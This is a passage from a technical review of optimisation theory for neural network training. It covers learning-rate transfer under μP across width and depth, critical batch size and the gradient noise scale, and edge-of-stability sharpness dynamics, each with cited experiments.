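- The hyperparameter gap, $b_n = |\nu_n - \nu_\infty|$, is the distance between their best settings.
- The cost of transferring, $c_n = \phi_\infty(\nu_n) - \phi_\infty(\nu_\infty)$, is the extra loss of an infinite network that uses the setting from width $n$.

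Weak transfer means that the best setting converges to a limit and that the loss rises measurably on either side of it. Hayou's theorem is a result of this kind. Near its minimum the loss is approximately a parabola, so the extra loss from transferring, $c_n$, is proportional to $b_n^2$, the square of the distance between the best setting and its limit. The curvature also limits that distance. If the loss changes by at most a constant multiple of $a_n$ at every setting, the best setting moves by at most about $\sqrt{a_n}$. So $c_n$ shrinks at least as fast as the loss gap $a_n$. Ghosh and colleagues call transfer fast if $c_n$ shrinks strictly faster than $a_n$.

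Suppose $a_n$ shrinks as $n^{-\alpha}$ and $b_n$ as $n^{-\beta}$. Then $c_n$ shrinks as $n^{-2\beta}$, and transfer is fast exactly when $\beta > \alpha/2$.

The same condition determines whether transfer beats tuning the large model directly. Take one hyperparameter, a compute budget $F$, and a cost of $n^2$ per training run. An engineer who tunes directly tries a grid of settings with spacing $\rho$, which takes about $1/\rho$ runs. The excess loss is about $n^{-\alpha}$ from the finite width plus $\rho^2$ from missing the exact optimum. The best use of the budget makes the two equal, so $\rho = n^{-\alpha/2}$. The search then costs $n^{2+\alpha/2}$, and the excess loss falls with the budget as

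$$F^{-\alpha/(2+\alpha/2)}$$

With transfer, the engineer spends part of the budget on a search at a small width $n$ and the rest on a single run at a large width of about $\sqrt{F}$. The single run leaves an excess loss of $F^{-\alpha/2}$, which is always better than direct tuning achieves. But the transferred setting is also slightly wrong. Its error is about $n^{-\beta}$ from the small width plus $\rho$ from the grid, and setting $\rho = n^{-\beta}$ makes the search cost $n^{2+\beta}$. This adds an excess loss of

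$$F^{-2\beta/(2+\beta)}$$

If $\beta = \alpha/2$, this matches the result for direct tuning. If $\beta$ is larger, transfer outperforms direct tuning as the budget grows.

Ghosh and colleagues proved that the condition holds in one case, random-features regression. The hidden layer keeps its random initial weights, training fits only the output weights, and the hyperparameter is a penalty on large output weights. The number of examples, the input dimension and the number of hidden units all grow in proportion, and width means the ratio of hidden units to input dimensions. The loss gap and the gap in the best penalty both shrink as one over this width (the penalty gap possibly faster), so $\alpha = \beta = 1$. A network ten times wider has a tenth of the loss gap but a hundredth of the extra loss from transferring. Under the compute assumption above, direct tuning reduces the excess loss as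 $F^{-0.4}$ and transfer as $F^{-0.5}$. A million times more compute would reduce it by a factor of about 250 with direct tuning and 1,000 with transfer.

The example gives some support to the reasoning behind transfer but provides little evidence about μP, because the network learns no features and has no learning rate to transfer.

### Two tasks on which transfer fails under μP

Ghosh and colleagues found tasks on which transfer gave no advantage even for networks that learn features under μP. In the first, they used Adam to train a two-layer network to classify random points in 64 dimensions by whether they lay inside a ball that contained half of them. The best learning rate appeared to approach a limit, but it kept drifting upwards with width and converged more slowly than the loss. The fitted exponents were close to $\beta = \alpha/2$, the break-even point. The researchers suspect that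 the task itself is the cause. A two-layer network needs an enormous number of units to represent a ball accurately, so a narrow network's training may be a poor guide to that of a very wide one.

The second task was a k-index model, in which the correct output depends only on the input's components along $k$ directions. The best learning rate shifted abruptly at width 8192, and the value that had been best at smaller widths was clearly worse for wider networks. An engineer who had checked several smaller widths could easily have concluded that the best learning rate had stopped changing with width.

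Both tasks are artificial, and the ball was chosen because it is hard for such networks, but they still show that correct exponents don't guarantee useful transfer. Something about ordinary training tasks must make the best learning rate converge quickly.

### A stable part of the loss and a remainder

Ghosh and colleagues conjecture that the reduction in loss from training has two parts. One comes from a few dominant directions in each weight matrix. It is nearly the same at every width and determines the best learning rate. The other comes from many weaker directions and grows with width, but it is not very sensitive to the learning rate. If this is right, the loss can keep falling as width increases while the best learning rate barely changes.

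To test the conjecture, they had to assign each bit of progress to a direction. For a small step, the change in loss is approximately the inner product of the gradient and the change in the weights. Real training oscillates too much for this to be accurate, so they used a running average of the weights, which follows a smoother path and reaches a similar or lower loss. For a matrix with gradient $G$ and weight change $\Delta W$, they computed

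$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(G^\top \Delta W + \Delta W^\top G\big)$$

The eigenvalues of $S$ add up to the change in loss from that matrix. Adding only the $k$ largest in absolute value, over all steps and matrices, gives the part of the loss reduction that comes from the dominant directions.

They applied this to small Llama-style language models with four layers and widths from 128 to 2048, trained with Adam on Wikipedia text. The best learning rate at width 128 was essentially optimal at every width, although the loss gap shrank only as about $n^{-0.52}$. With $k = 60$, the dominant part accounted for most of the loss reduction and was almost identical across widths. The remainder improved with width, especially late in training. Near the optimum, it was also less sensitive to the learning rate than the dominant part was.

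This fits the conjecture well. However, when the researchers compared learning rates, they chose the cut-off $k$ with an algorithm that looks for a stable dominant part and a flat remainder, so finding both is less surprising than if they had fixed the cut-off beforehand. They describe the evidence as qualitative, since measuring the convergence rates at this scale would take too many training runs.

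If transfer depends on a few dominant directions, it should be weaker with Muon, a recent alternative to Adam that adjusts each update to move a weight matrix about equally far in all directions rather than mainly in a few. In the same Llama experiment, the best learning rate shifted more with width under Muon than under Adam, and the best learning rate at width 128 was noticeably suboptimal in the widest models. Only about the first 10 components were stable across widths, compared with about 60 for Adam. Muon still trained better models overall, despite the weaker transfer.

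Further experiments tested Dion, a relative of Muon that restricts each update to a chosen number of directions. A tighter restriction greatly improved transfer, as the conjecture predicts, but the decomposition still looked much like Muon's. When GPT-2 was trained on web text, Muon's best learning rate again changed with width, but the loss was so flat around it that the transferred rate worked almost as well. The researchers suspect that optimizers like Muon need a different definition of the stable part.

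### Easy and hard examples

Ghosh and colleagues examined what the network learns in the stable part, using two-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10 with stochastic gradient descent. They split each image's loss change among the same ranked components and calculated the average rank at which the network learned the image. A low average means that the network learned the image through the dominant directions. At width 128, the mean over all images was about 13, so the network learned most images mainly through these directions.

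The lowest-scoring images were simple pictures of aeroplanes, and the highest-scoring were cluttered pictures that the network never learned well. The set of easy images was more consistent across network widths and random starting weights than the set of hard ones.

The researchers then measured the best learning rate separately for each group of images, using the same networks and training runs. On the easiest 25% of the validation images, the best rate was nearly the same at every width and close to the best rate for the full set. On the hardest 5%, it fell as width increased, and the best rate from the narrow network transferred noticeably worse.

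Transfer can therefore look perfect on average but fail on the examples that matter most to a particular user. Ghosh and colleagues point out that this could happen if a model is eventually used off-distribution and mostly on hard examples. They have not yet tested whether transfer is poor on hard examples in language models.

### Weight decay and the later stages of training

The derivation of μP assumes that the contributions of weight updates add up in full. This describes the first steps well, but full training runs take many thousands of steps. *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer in Practice* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) argues that the assumption holds only briefly in realistic large-scale training, according to the summary by Pot, Lefebvre and colleagues in *Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers*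 (2026). In this account, weight decay keeps the changes in a network's representations similar across widths for most of the run, and μP acts mainly as a warmup, a period of reduced learning rates at the start.

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. Over roughly 1/(learning rate × decay coefficient) steps, the initial weights fade, and the size of the weights comes to depend on the balance between growth from the updates and shrinkage from the decay. If Kosson and colleagues are right, the infinite-width theory explains less of the success of transfer than is usually thought. An aggregate theory could still explain that success, because the size of the updates relative to the weights is also a summary quantity.

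In *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), Seo, Lee and colleagues found that removing weight decay changed the loss by at most 0.4%. But their runs lasted 2,000 steps, less than the time weight decay needs to take full effect, so the researchers say their experiment does not test the longer runs that Kosson and colleagues studied.

Their main result also fits poorly with the standard explanation. The models combined Transformer layers with state-space layers, which carry information along a text in a running summary. μP's proofs do not cover state-space layers, and the models failed the usual check that activations stay the same size at every width. The best learning rate under plain μP was still the same at widths 256, 512 and 1024 in all seven architectures. A more elaborate rule, derived for state-space layers, did worse. Seo and colleagues credit Adam's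 rescaling of each weight's gradient for much of plain μP's success. However, their main search tried learning rates about a factor of three apart, so it would have missed smaller shifts.

In *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers*, Shigida, Hanin and Gromov (2026) measured the alignment between updates and activations instead of assuming it. They studied a Transformer that keeps its weight vectors and activations at a fixed length, and whose published settings did not transfer across width. The contributions of its updates added up only partly, so their sum grew more slowly than $n$. Using the same reasoning as μP but with the measured alignment, they reduced the hidden learning rate as $n^{-3/4}$, where μP would use $1/n$. For a model 16 times as wide, this means dividing the rate by 8 instead of 16. Their rule transferred somewhat better than μP.

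### Transfer across depth

Engineers usually make large models deeper as well as wider, and here theorists disagree about the rule itself. In a Transformer, each block adds its output to a running total:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + D^{-p}\, F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the total before block $\ell$, $F_\ell$ is the block's computation and $D$ is now the number of blocks. The exponent $p$ determines how much each block contributes as the network gets deeper. The counting argument for width applies again. If the contributions of $D$ blocks are independent, their sum grows as $\sqrt{D}$, and $p = 1/2$ keeps it steady. If they all point the same way, it grows as $D$, which requires $p = 1$.

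Shigida and colleagues review the dispute over which value of $p$ to use. *Tensor Programs VI* (2023) favours $p = 1/2$ because it lets different blocks learn different features, but acknowledges that this choice is defective when a block contains several layers, as every Transformer block does. Noci and colleagues saw this problem in their experiments. With one layer per block, sharpness stayed consistent and the best learning rate transferred across depth, but neither held with two.

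Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed CompleteP, which uses $p = 1$. They observed transfer with $p = 1$ but not with $p = 1/2$, and argued that only $p = 1$ keeps the network from becoming effectively linear in each layer's weights as depth grows. But Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) observed transfer with both values. Shigida and colleagues conclude that it appears uncontested that $p = 1$ gives transfer, though its blocks may learn less varied features, and that it is unsettled whether other values do. Pot and colleagues have since extended the $p = 1$ rule to a family of optimizers related to Muon.

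Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks*, derive a rule in which the learning rate falls as depth to the power $-3/2$, with each Transformer block counting as two units of depth. Going from 12 blocks to 48 would divide the learning rate by about 8, whereas CompleteP leaves Adam's learning rate unchanged as depth grows. The two rules don't strictly contradict each other, since they scale the blocks differently and Wu and colleagues derive theirs for plain gradient descent. Wu and colleagues' derivation considers only the size of the first update, and they calibrate the rule on short runs, so what happens later in training remains an open question, as it does for μP.

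### Fitting a law instead of deriving one

An engineer can also skip the theory, measure the best learning rate on several small models and extrapolate. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with transfer in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* Their models were mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token. From models with 550 million to 3 billion weights, they obtained

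$$\eta_{\text{best}} \propto N^{-0.22}\, T^{-0.35}$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $T$ the number of training tokens. Tripling the model's size lowers the best learning rate by about 22%, as does doubling the data. The theory of μP does not cover the second effect. Shigida and colleagues measured a similar exponent, $-1/3$, for their normalized Transformers.

Zhou and colleagues then trained models with 4 billion and 12 billion weights on 500 billion tokens, once with the fitted learning rate and once with settings transferred from a 2-billion-weight model. At both sizes, the model trained with the fitted rate did better on multiple-choice tests in English and Chinese. Zhou and colleagues also searched for separate learning rates for different parts of the network and found almost no improvement over a single rate. This goes against one of the main arguments for μP, that a single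 learning rate is an increasingly bad compromise between layers.

The comparison is the largest of its kind here, but it doesn't isolate the width rule. The 12-billion-weight model also relied on transfer rules for depth, weight decay and training length. The 4-billion-weight model differed from the small one only in width and training length. If the number of weights grows as the square of the width, the 4-billion-weight model was about 1.4 times as wide as the small one, and μP would have lowered its hidden learning rate by about 30%. An error in such a small correction is unlikely to explain a large loss of quality. The different initial weights, or the extrapolation from 200 billion tokens to 500 billion, seem more likely causes.

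A fitted law's exponents come from one architecture and one text dataset, and the method doesn't indicate when they will stop applying. μP's exponents at least have a derivation, so when they fail, researchers can check which of its assumptions no longer holds.

### How the data matter

μP's exponents don't depend on the training data, but their usefulness partly does. Under μP, a learning rate taken from a small model was nearly optimal for Wikipedia text but gave no advantage on the ball task. On CIFAR-10, it worked well for easy images and less well for hard ones.

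In Hayou's formula for the first step, the best learning rate depends on how similar the inputs are to one another and on how the correct outputs line up with those similarities. Many different tasks share these properties. For example, reversing the sign of every correct output makes the network learn the opposite function but leaves the best learning rate unchanged, because $y$ appears twice in both the numerator and the denominator.

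## Predicting useful batch sizes from gradient noise

μP does not determine the batch size. Developers can split a batch among many processors, so larger batches let a training run finish sooner, but beyond some size they mostly waste computation. That size differs enormously between tasks. An aggregate theory from 2018 predicts roughly where it lies from the noise in the gradient.

### Why larger batches help only up to a point

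SGD estimates $G$, the gradient over all the data, by averaging the gradients of $B$ random examples. These gradients vary from example to example, so their average differs from $G$ by a random error. The error has covariance $\Sigma/B$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of single-example gradients, so quadrupling the batch halves the error's typical size.

If the batch is very small, the error is much larger than $G$ and each step is mostly noise. One step on a batch twice the size achieves about as much as two steps on the original batch, and takes half the time if there are enough processors. If the batch is very large, any two batches give nearly the same gradient, so doubling the batch size doubles the computation per step but adds almost no progress.

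### Changing the learning rate with the batch size

A larger batch means fewer steps per pass through the data, so each step should be longer. For SGD, engineers found by experiment that the learning rate $\eta$ should grow in proportion to the batch size. This is the linear scaling rule. Theorists later explained it with a stochastic differential equation, which treats training as smooth motion with random jitter:

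$$d\theta = -\nabla L(\theta)\,dt + \sqrt{\frac{\eta}{B}}\;\Sigma^{1/2}\,dW$$

The first term moves the weights downhill. In the second, $W$ is Brownian motion, a mathematical model of random motion. The learning rate and batch size enter the equation only through their ratio, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. Each training step covers a time equal to the learning rate $\eta$, so after the doubling the network follows statistically the same path in half as many steps.

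Adam needs a different rule because it divides each gradient by its typical size. When noise dominates, that size is proportional to $1/\sqrt{B}$. Quadrupling the batch halves it, so each Adam step moves the network twice as far along the true gradient. Also doubling the learning rate makes that movement four times as large, which makes up for taking a quarter as many steps. The random part of each step has a variance of about $\eta^2$, so the total variance over the run also stays the same. The learning rate should therefore grow as $\sqrt{B}$, which is called the square-root scaling rule.

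Malladi, Lyu and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* that Adam approximately follows a stochastic differential equation, provided that noise dominates the gradient. Their full rule also shortens Adam's running averages. If the batch grows by a factor $\kappa$, a decay factor $\beta$ becomes $1 - \kappa(1-\beta)$. For the common value $\beta = 0.9$, the new decay factor is zero at a tenfold increase and negative beyond that, so the rule no longer gives a valid setting. In tests on CIFAR-10 with batches from 256 to 8192, performance changed by at most 3%.

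### The gradient noise scale

Both rules have to fail once the batch is large enough that noise no longer dominates. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, estimated where this happens by asking how much one step of SGD can reduce the loss. If $G_B$ is the gradient from a batch of size $B$, the expected loss after the step is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\,L(\theta - \eta G_B) \approx L(\theta) - \eta\,|G|^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\left(G^\top H G + \frac{\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma)}{B}\right)$$

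where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The term in $\eta$ is the progress from moving downhill. The terms in $\eta^2$ are the cost of overshooting, partly from curvature along the gradient and partly from noise. The best learning rate and the resulting reduction in loss are

$$\eta_{\text{best}} = \frac{\eta_{\max}}{1 + \mathcal{B}/B}, \qquad \Delta L = \frac{\Delta L_{\max}}{1 + \mathcal{B}/B}, \qquad \mathcal{B} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma)}{G^\top H G}$$

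where $\eta_{\max}$ and $\Delta L_{\max}$ are the values without noise. When $B$ is much smaller than $\mathcal{B}$, the best learning rate is proportional to $B$, as in the linear rule. When $B$ is much larger, it levels off.

The Hessian is expensive to compute. If the loss curves equally in every direction, which McCandlish and colleagues admit is unrealistic, it cancels and leaves the simple gradient noise scale:

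$$\mathcal{B}_{\text{simple}} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{|G|^2}$$

The noise scale is the variance of single-example gradients, summed over all the weights, divided by the squared length of the average gradient. If the summed variance is 1,000 times the squared length, the noise scale is 1,000, and in a batch of 1,000 examples the noise is as large as the average gradient.

Measuring the gradient noise scale takes almost no extra computation when training runs on several processors. Each processor computes a gradient on its own share of the batch, and the average of these is the gradient for the whole batch. The expected squared length of a gradient computed on $B$ examples is $|G|^2 + \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/B$, where $G$ is the true gradient and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the per-example gradients. The squared lengths at the two batch sizes therefore give two equations for the two unknowns,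 $|G|^2$ and $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$.

### The trade-off between steps and examples

Since noise reduces progress per step by a factor of $1 + \mathcal{B}/B$, it takes that many noisy steps to match one noise-free step, and they use $B + \mathcal{B}$ examples. Suppose a noise-free run would reach some target loss in $S_{\min}$ steps, and the noise scale stays constant. A run with batch size $B$ then needs

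$$S = S_{\min}\left(1 + \frac{\mathcal{B}}{B}\right) \text{ steps and } E = S_{\min}\,(\mathcal{B} + B) \text{ examples.}$$

With tiny batches, the number of examples approaches its minimum, $E_{\min} = \mathcal{B}\,S_{\min}$. So $S/S_{\min} - 1 = \mathcal{B}/B$ and $E/E_{\min} - 1 = B/\mathcal{B}$, and multiplying the two gives

$$\left(\frac{S}{S_{\min}} - 1\right)\left(\frac{E}{E_{\min}} - 1\right) = 1$$

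If the batch size equals the noise scale, both brackets are 1, so the run takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples.

If the noise scale is 1,000 and the minimum number of steps is 10,000, the minimum number of examples is their product, 10 million. Training with batches of 1,000 then takes 20,000 steps and 20 million examples. Batches of 100 reduce the total to 11 million examples but require 110,000 steps, while batches of 10,000 require only 11,000 steps but use 110 million examples.

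McCandlish and colleagues define the critical batch size as $E_{\min}/S_{\min}$, which they find by fitting the curve to real training runs. The theory predicts that this batch size roughly equals the noise scale averaged over the run.

### The original test

To test this, McCandlish and colleagues trained networks at many batch sizes, tuned the learning rate separately for each, and counted the steps and examples needed to reach given levels of performance. They measured the noise scale in a single well-tuned run per task. The table gives averages over training, and the last column is the noise scale divided by the critical batch size.

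| Task | Critical batch size | Simple noise scale | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (classifying handwritten digits) | 200 images | 900 | 4.5 |
| SVHN (classifying house numbers) | 500 images | 4,000 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 900 images | 2,000 | 2.2 |
| ImageNet (classifying photographs) | 15,000 images | 30,000 | 2 |
| Autoencoder (compressing and rebuilding SVHN images) | 40 images | 2 | 0.05 |
| Variational autoencoder (a version with added randomness) | 200 images | 10 | 0.05 |
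| Billion Word (predicting text) | 100,000 tokens | 150,000 | 1.5 |
| Dota 1v1 (a video game) | 3,000,000 frames | 300,000 | 0.1 |

The curve fitted most tasks well, including several Atari games. The comparison in the table is a harder test, because each curve fit has two adjustable constants, $S_{\min}$ and $E_{\min}$, while nobody fitted the noise scale to the critical batch size.

The paper describes the agreement as correct to within an order of magnitude, which is somewhat generous. The noise scale was 20 times too small for the autoencoders and 8 times too large for SVHN. Still, the critical batch size varied by a factor of 75,000 across these tasks. Anyone who guessed the same number for all of them would be wrong by a factor of at least 270 on some task. (The paper's own range, from 20 to over 10 million, extends to the five-player version of Dota. There the researchers could not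 afford to measure the critical batch size and used the batch size of the team that trained the agent as a lower bound.)

Both quantities usually grew by a factor of ten or more during training. As the loss falls, the average gradient shrinks, while the differences between individual examples' gradients remain. Language models of different sizes had about the same noise scale at equal loss.

The noise scale also depends on the learning rate and batch size used in training. When McCandlish and colleagues briefly reduced $\eta/B$ by a factor of 16, the noise scale rose by a factor of 16. It returned to roughly its old value when they restored the settings. With a low learning rate, the weights settle closer to a minimum, where the average gradient is smaller and the noise scale is therefore larger. A measurement from a badly tuned run can thus be far off.

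### Language models since 2024

OpenAI's report on GPT-3 mentioned the noise scale, and other developers adopted it. But its derivation assumes SGD and equal curvature in all directions, whereas language models train with Adam on losses whose curvature differs greatly between directions. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) therefore measured the critical batch size directly, using versions of the open language model OLMo with 1 billion and 7 billion weights.

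They took copies of a model saved at various points in training and trained each for another 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes, adjusting the learning rate by the square-root rule. They defined the critical batch size as the largest batch size whose loss stayed within 0.01 of the loss at smaller batch sizes. In both models, the critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens. The noise scale was too low by several orders of magnitude, and in the larger model it did not follow the same trend.

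In *OpenGNS*, Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026) found smaller errors in 433 training runs under μP. The noise scale was below the useful batch size for language models and for diffusion models, which generate images, and above it for image classifiers. The original study had found the same pattern for its image models. Aach and colleagues suggest that uneven curvature is a cause, since large differences in word frequency are known to produce it.

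Part of the disagreement comes from how the critical batch size is defined. Under the original definition, a run at the critical batch size uses twice the minimum number of examples. Aach and colleagues allow only 20% more than the minimum, and the gap for classifiers largely closes under the original definition. Merrill and colleagues instead test whether the loss recovers after the batch size changes. Aach and colleagues consider this closer to measuring the largest batch that does not spoil training. That would give a larger number, though probably not by orders of magnitude.

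Other researchers skip the noise scale and fit a law to full training runs. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained language models with 85 million to 1.2 billion weights and found that the critical batch size depends mainly on the amount of training data. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives their fit as

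$$B_{\text{crit}} \approx 22.9\; T^{0.47}$$

where $T$ is the total number of training tokens and $B_{\text{crit}}$ is also in tokens. Ten times more data roughly triples the critical batch size. For 600 billion tokens the formula gives about 8 million, half of the plateau that Merrill and colleagues measured, which is fairly close given the different definitions. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, also found a power law in the amount of data that does not depend on model size.

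This account and the noise-scale theory can't both be exactly right. In the noise-scale theory, the critical batch size grows as the loss falls. A larger model usually has a lower loss after the same amount of data, so its critical batch size should be larger. The effect may be too small to see over the range of sizes tested.

The theory also fails to predict that the lowest loss for a given amount of data often comes from a batch larger than one example. In the formula for $E$, smaller batches always need fewer examples, so the most data-efficient batch is a single example, as *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) points out. Bergsma and colleagues fitted a separate power law for the optimal batch size.

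The learning-rate rules have held up better, though only approximately. McCandlish and colleagues found that with Adam the best learning rate grew with batch size as $B^{0.5}$ to $B^{1}$, depending on the task, before levelling off. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) measured an exponent of 0.56 for a language model. The loss at the best learning rate was almost the same for batches of 256,000 and 1 million tokens.

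### Starting small and growing the batch

If the critical batch size rises during training, a developer can start with small batches and enlarge them later. McCandlish and colleagues derived the best schedule, in which the batch size grows as the square root of the noise scale, but predicted a saving of only about 4% for their SVHN classifier.

Merrill and colleagues tried a similar schedule on the 1-billion-weight OLMo over 608 billion tokens. They started with 1,024 documents per batch and doubled the batch size twice, as their measurements allowed. The run took 43% fewer steps than one with a constant batch size of 1,024. After a final phase of training, its loss was 2.543, compared with 2.549 for the constant-batch run.

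A third run used batches of 4,096 documents from the start, which should have been harmful early on. It took 75% fewer steps and reached a loss of 2.551. All three losses are within 0.01 of each other, a difference the researchers had treated as noise when they measured the critical batch size. The experiment shows that growing the batch is safe, but it is weak evidence that starting with an oversized batch is harmful.

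### A general curve with a measured constant

The theory predicts the shape of the trade-off curve between training steps and training examples, and this shape is the same for a digit classifier and a game-playing agent. Where the curve bends depends on one constant, the critical batch size, which the theory relates only roughly to gradient noise. The theory also predicts that the learning rate scales with batch size for SGD and with the square root of batch size for Adam.

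Calculating the noise scale requires gradients from a network that has already reached the loss in question, so no one can calculate it from the dataset before training. A smaller network will do, however. Aach and colleagues found that, at equal loss, the noise scale stayed about the same across model sizes up to 1 billion weights. The noise scale is unreliable for language models, so their developers need either the extra training runs that Merrill and colleagues used or a law fitted to many full runs.

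Other training data would change the constant, often by orders of magnitude. The critical batch size also depends on the performance measure. *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences* (2026) studied a model that predicts what users of a service will do next. The model's critical batch size was about 570 for the loss but a third of that for measures that reward placing the right item near the top of a list.

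The noise scale thus depends on the data, unlike μP's exponents. It measures how much the direction of the weight update varies between examples, but not what the network learns from the update. In the maze example, an agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red objects might well have different noise scales, but the theory gives no way to tell from the two numbers which agent is which.

The theory also does not cover behaviour off-distribution, because it was derived only for the training loss. Merrill and colleagues measured how much probability their models gave to the correct answers in a set of question-answering tests. The run with the growing batch had the lowest training loss but did slightly worse on these tests than the run with small batches throughout. The difference is small and may be due to chance, but a batch size that does not harm the training loss could still harm the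 model's performance in other ways.

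## Predicting the curvature at which training settles

When every batch contains the whole dataset, real networks oscillate during training, and the loss often rises from one step to the next. The differential equation for SGD in the previous section doesn't predict this, because its random jitter vanishes and leaves only smooth downhill motion. During this full-batch training, the sharpness (the largest curvature of the loss) usually settles near a value that one can calculate from the learning rate alone.

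### The stability threshold

On the parabola $L(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda x^2$, with curvature $\lambda$ and its minimum at zero, the gradient is $\lambda x$. A step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ therefore gives

$$x_{\text{new}} = x - \eta\lambda x = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,x$$

The error shrinks if the factor $1 - \eta\lambda$ lies between $-1$ and $1$, which for positive curvature means $\lambda < 2/\eta$. With $\eta = 0.02$, the threshold is 100. At a curvature of 90, the factor is $-0.8$, so $x$ jumps across the minimum at every step, but only about 1% of the error is left after 20 steps. At a curvature of 110, the factor is $-1.2$, and the error grows to 38 times its initial size after 20 steps.

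A network has many weights, and its loss curves differently in different directions. On a quadratic approximation of the loss, gradient descent acts separately along each eigenvector of the Hessian, so a single direction with curvature above $2/\eta$ is enough for divergence. (Standard momentum, which adds a fraction $\beta$ of the previous step to each new one, raises the threshold to $(2 + 2\beta)/\eta$. With $\beta = 0.9$ and the same learning rate, that is 190.)

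### Sharpness rises to the threshold and stays there

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) measured sharpness throughout full-batch training. While sharpness was below the threshold $2/\eta$, it almost always kept rising, which they call progressive sharpening. When it reached $2/\eta$, it stopped rising and hovered at or just above that value. The loss then went up and down from step to step but still fell over longer periods. They named this regime the edge of stability.

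They saw it at a range of learning rates in eleven architectures trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, in standard image networks on the full dataset, and in a Transformer on WikiText-2. In one experiment they trained a network at $\eta = 2/200$ until its sharpness had settled, then cut the learning rate to $2/300$. Sharpness immediately started to rise again and stopped at the new threshold, so the learning rate had been limiting it.

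Engineers could avoid the regime with a small enough learning rate, but training would be very slow. For the standard image network VGG, sharpness would rise from about 6 to 2,228 if the steps were infinitesimally small. Keeping sharpness below the threshold throughout training would require a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. At a learning rate of 0.16, where the threshold is 12.5, the same network finished training in 329 steps.

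The prediction applies only when sharpness reaches $2/\eta$, which does not always happen. Sharpness rises less in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, it also tends to fall again near the end of training. Nobody has a general explanation of why sharpness rises.

### Why training does not diverge

Gradient descent diverges on a quadratic whose curvature is above the threshold, so something the quadratic approximation leaves out must stabilize real training. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, found that this stabilizing effect comes from the cubic term of the Taylor expansion, which describes how the curvature changes as the parameters change.

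A valley shows the idea. Let $z$ be the position along the valley floor, $x$ the distance from the floor, $f(z)$ the height of the floor and $k(z)$ the curvature across the valley:

$$L = f(z) + \tfrac{1}{2}k(z)\,x^2$$

The gradient along the valley is $f'(z) + \tfrac{1}{2}k'(z)\,x^2$. The first term is the slope of the floor. The second pushes the weights towards places where the curvature $k$ is smaller and the valley is wider. Since $x^2$ is the same on both sides of the valley, bouncing from side to side doesn't cancel this push, and larger oscillations make it stronger.

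In a real network, let $x_t$ be the displacement along the sharpest direction at step $t$, and $y_t$ the amount by which sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$. Write $S$ for the sharpness, $\alpha = -\nabla L \cdot \nabla S$ for the rate at which ordinary descent raises it, and $\beta = \lVert\nabla S\rVert^2$ for the strength of the push. Then, approximately,

$$x_{t+1} = -(1 + \eta y_t)\,x_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta\left(\alpha - \tfrac{1}{2}\beta x_t^2\right)$$

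These equations produce a cycle:

1. While the oscillation is small, sharpness rises by $\eta\alpha$ at each step.
2. Once sharpness passes $2/\eta$, the oscillation grows. At $\eta = 0.02$ and a sharpness of 105, each step multiplies $x$ by $-1.1$.
3. When $x^2$ exceeds $2\alpha/\beta$, the push outweighs the rise, and sharpness begins to fall.
4. When sharpness is back below $2/\eta$, the oscillation shrinks and the cycle starts again.

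After a change of variables, the equations for the oscillation and the sharpness become a standard predator-prey model, with the oscillation as predator and the sharpness as prey. Damian and colleagues proved, under conditions they checked on standard networks, that gradient descent stays close to a path that lowers the loss while keeping sharpness at or below $2/\eta$. They assumed that only one direction is unstable at a time, but usually several are, and their interactions can be chaotic.

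### The central flow

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, avoided this difficulty by predicting only the average path. The displacement $x$ averages to zero over the oscillation, but its square does not. Calling that average $\sigma^2$ and averaging the gradient, they obtained a smooth equation for the weights $w$:

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\left[\nabla L(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\,\nabla S(w)\right]$$

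The second term penalizes sharpness. Only one value of its strength, $\sigma^2 = 2\alpha/\beta$, keeps sharpness at exactly $2/\eta$. In the cycle above, sharpness stops rising at this same oscillation size. Below the threshold the penalty is zero, and the equation reduces to ordinary smooth descent. When several directions reach the threshold together, a covariance matrix replaces $\sigma^2$, and similar conditions determine it uniquely, so the theory has no constants to fit.

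In this equation, the learning rate sets how fast the weights move and, through the limit $2/\eta$, also changes where they go. Two learning rates can therefore produce different networks, even if both runs reach the same low loss.

The researchers derived similar flows for RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, and for a simplified version that uses one step size for all weights. At the edge of stability, the simplified optimizer's actual step size averages $2/S$ regardless of the learning rate, which only changes the strength of the penalty. A higher learning rate can slow progress at first, then speed it up by leading the network to flatter regions, where the optimizer can take larger steps.

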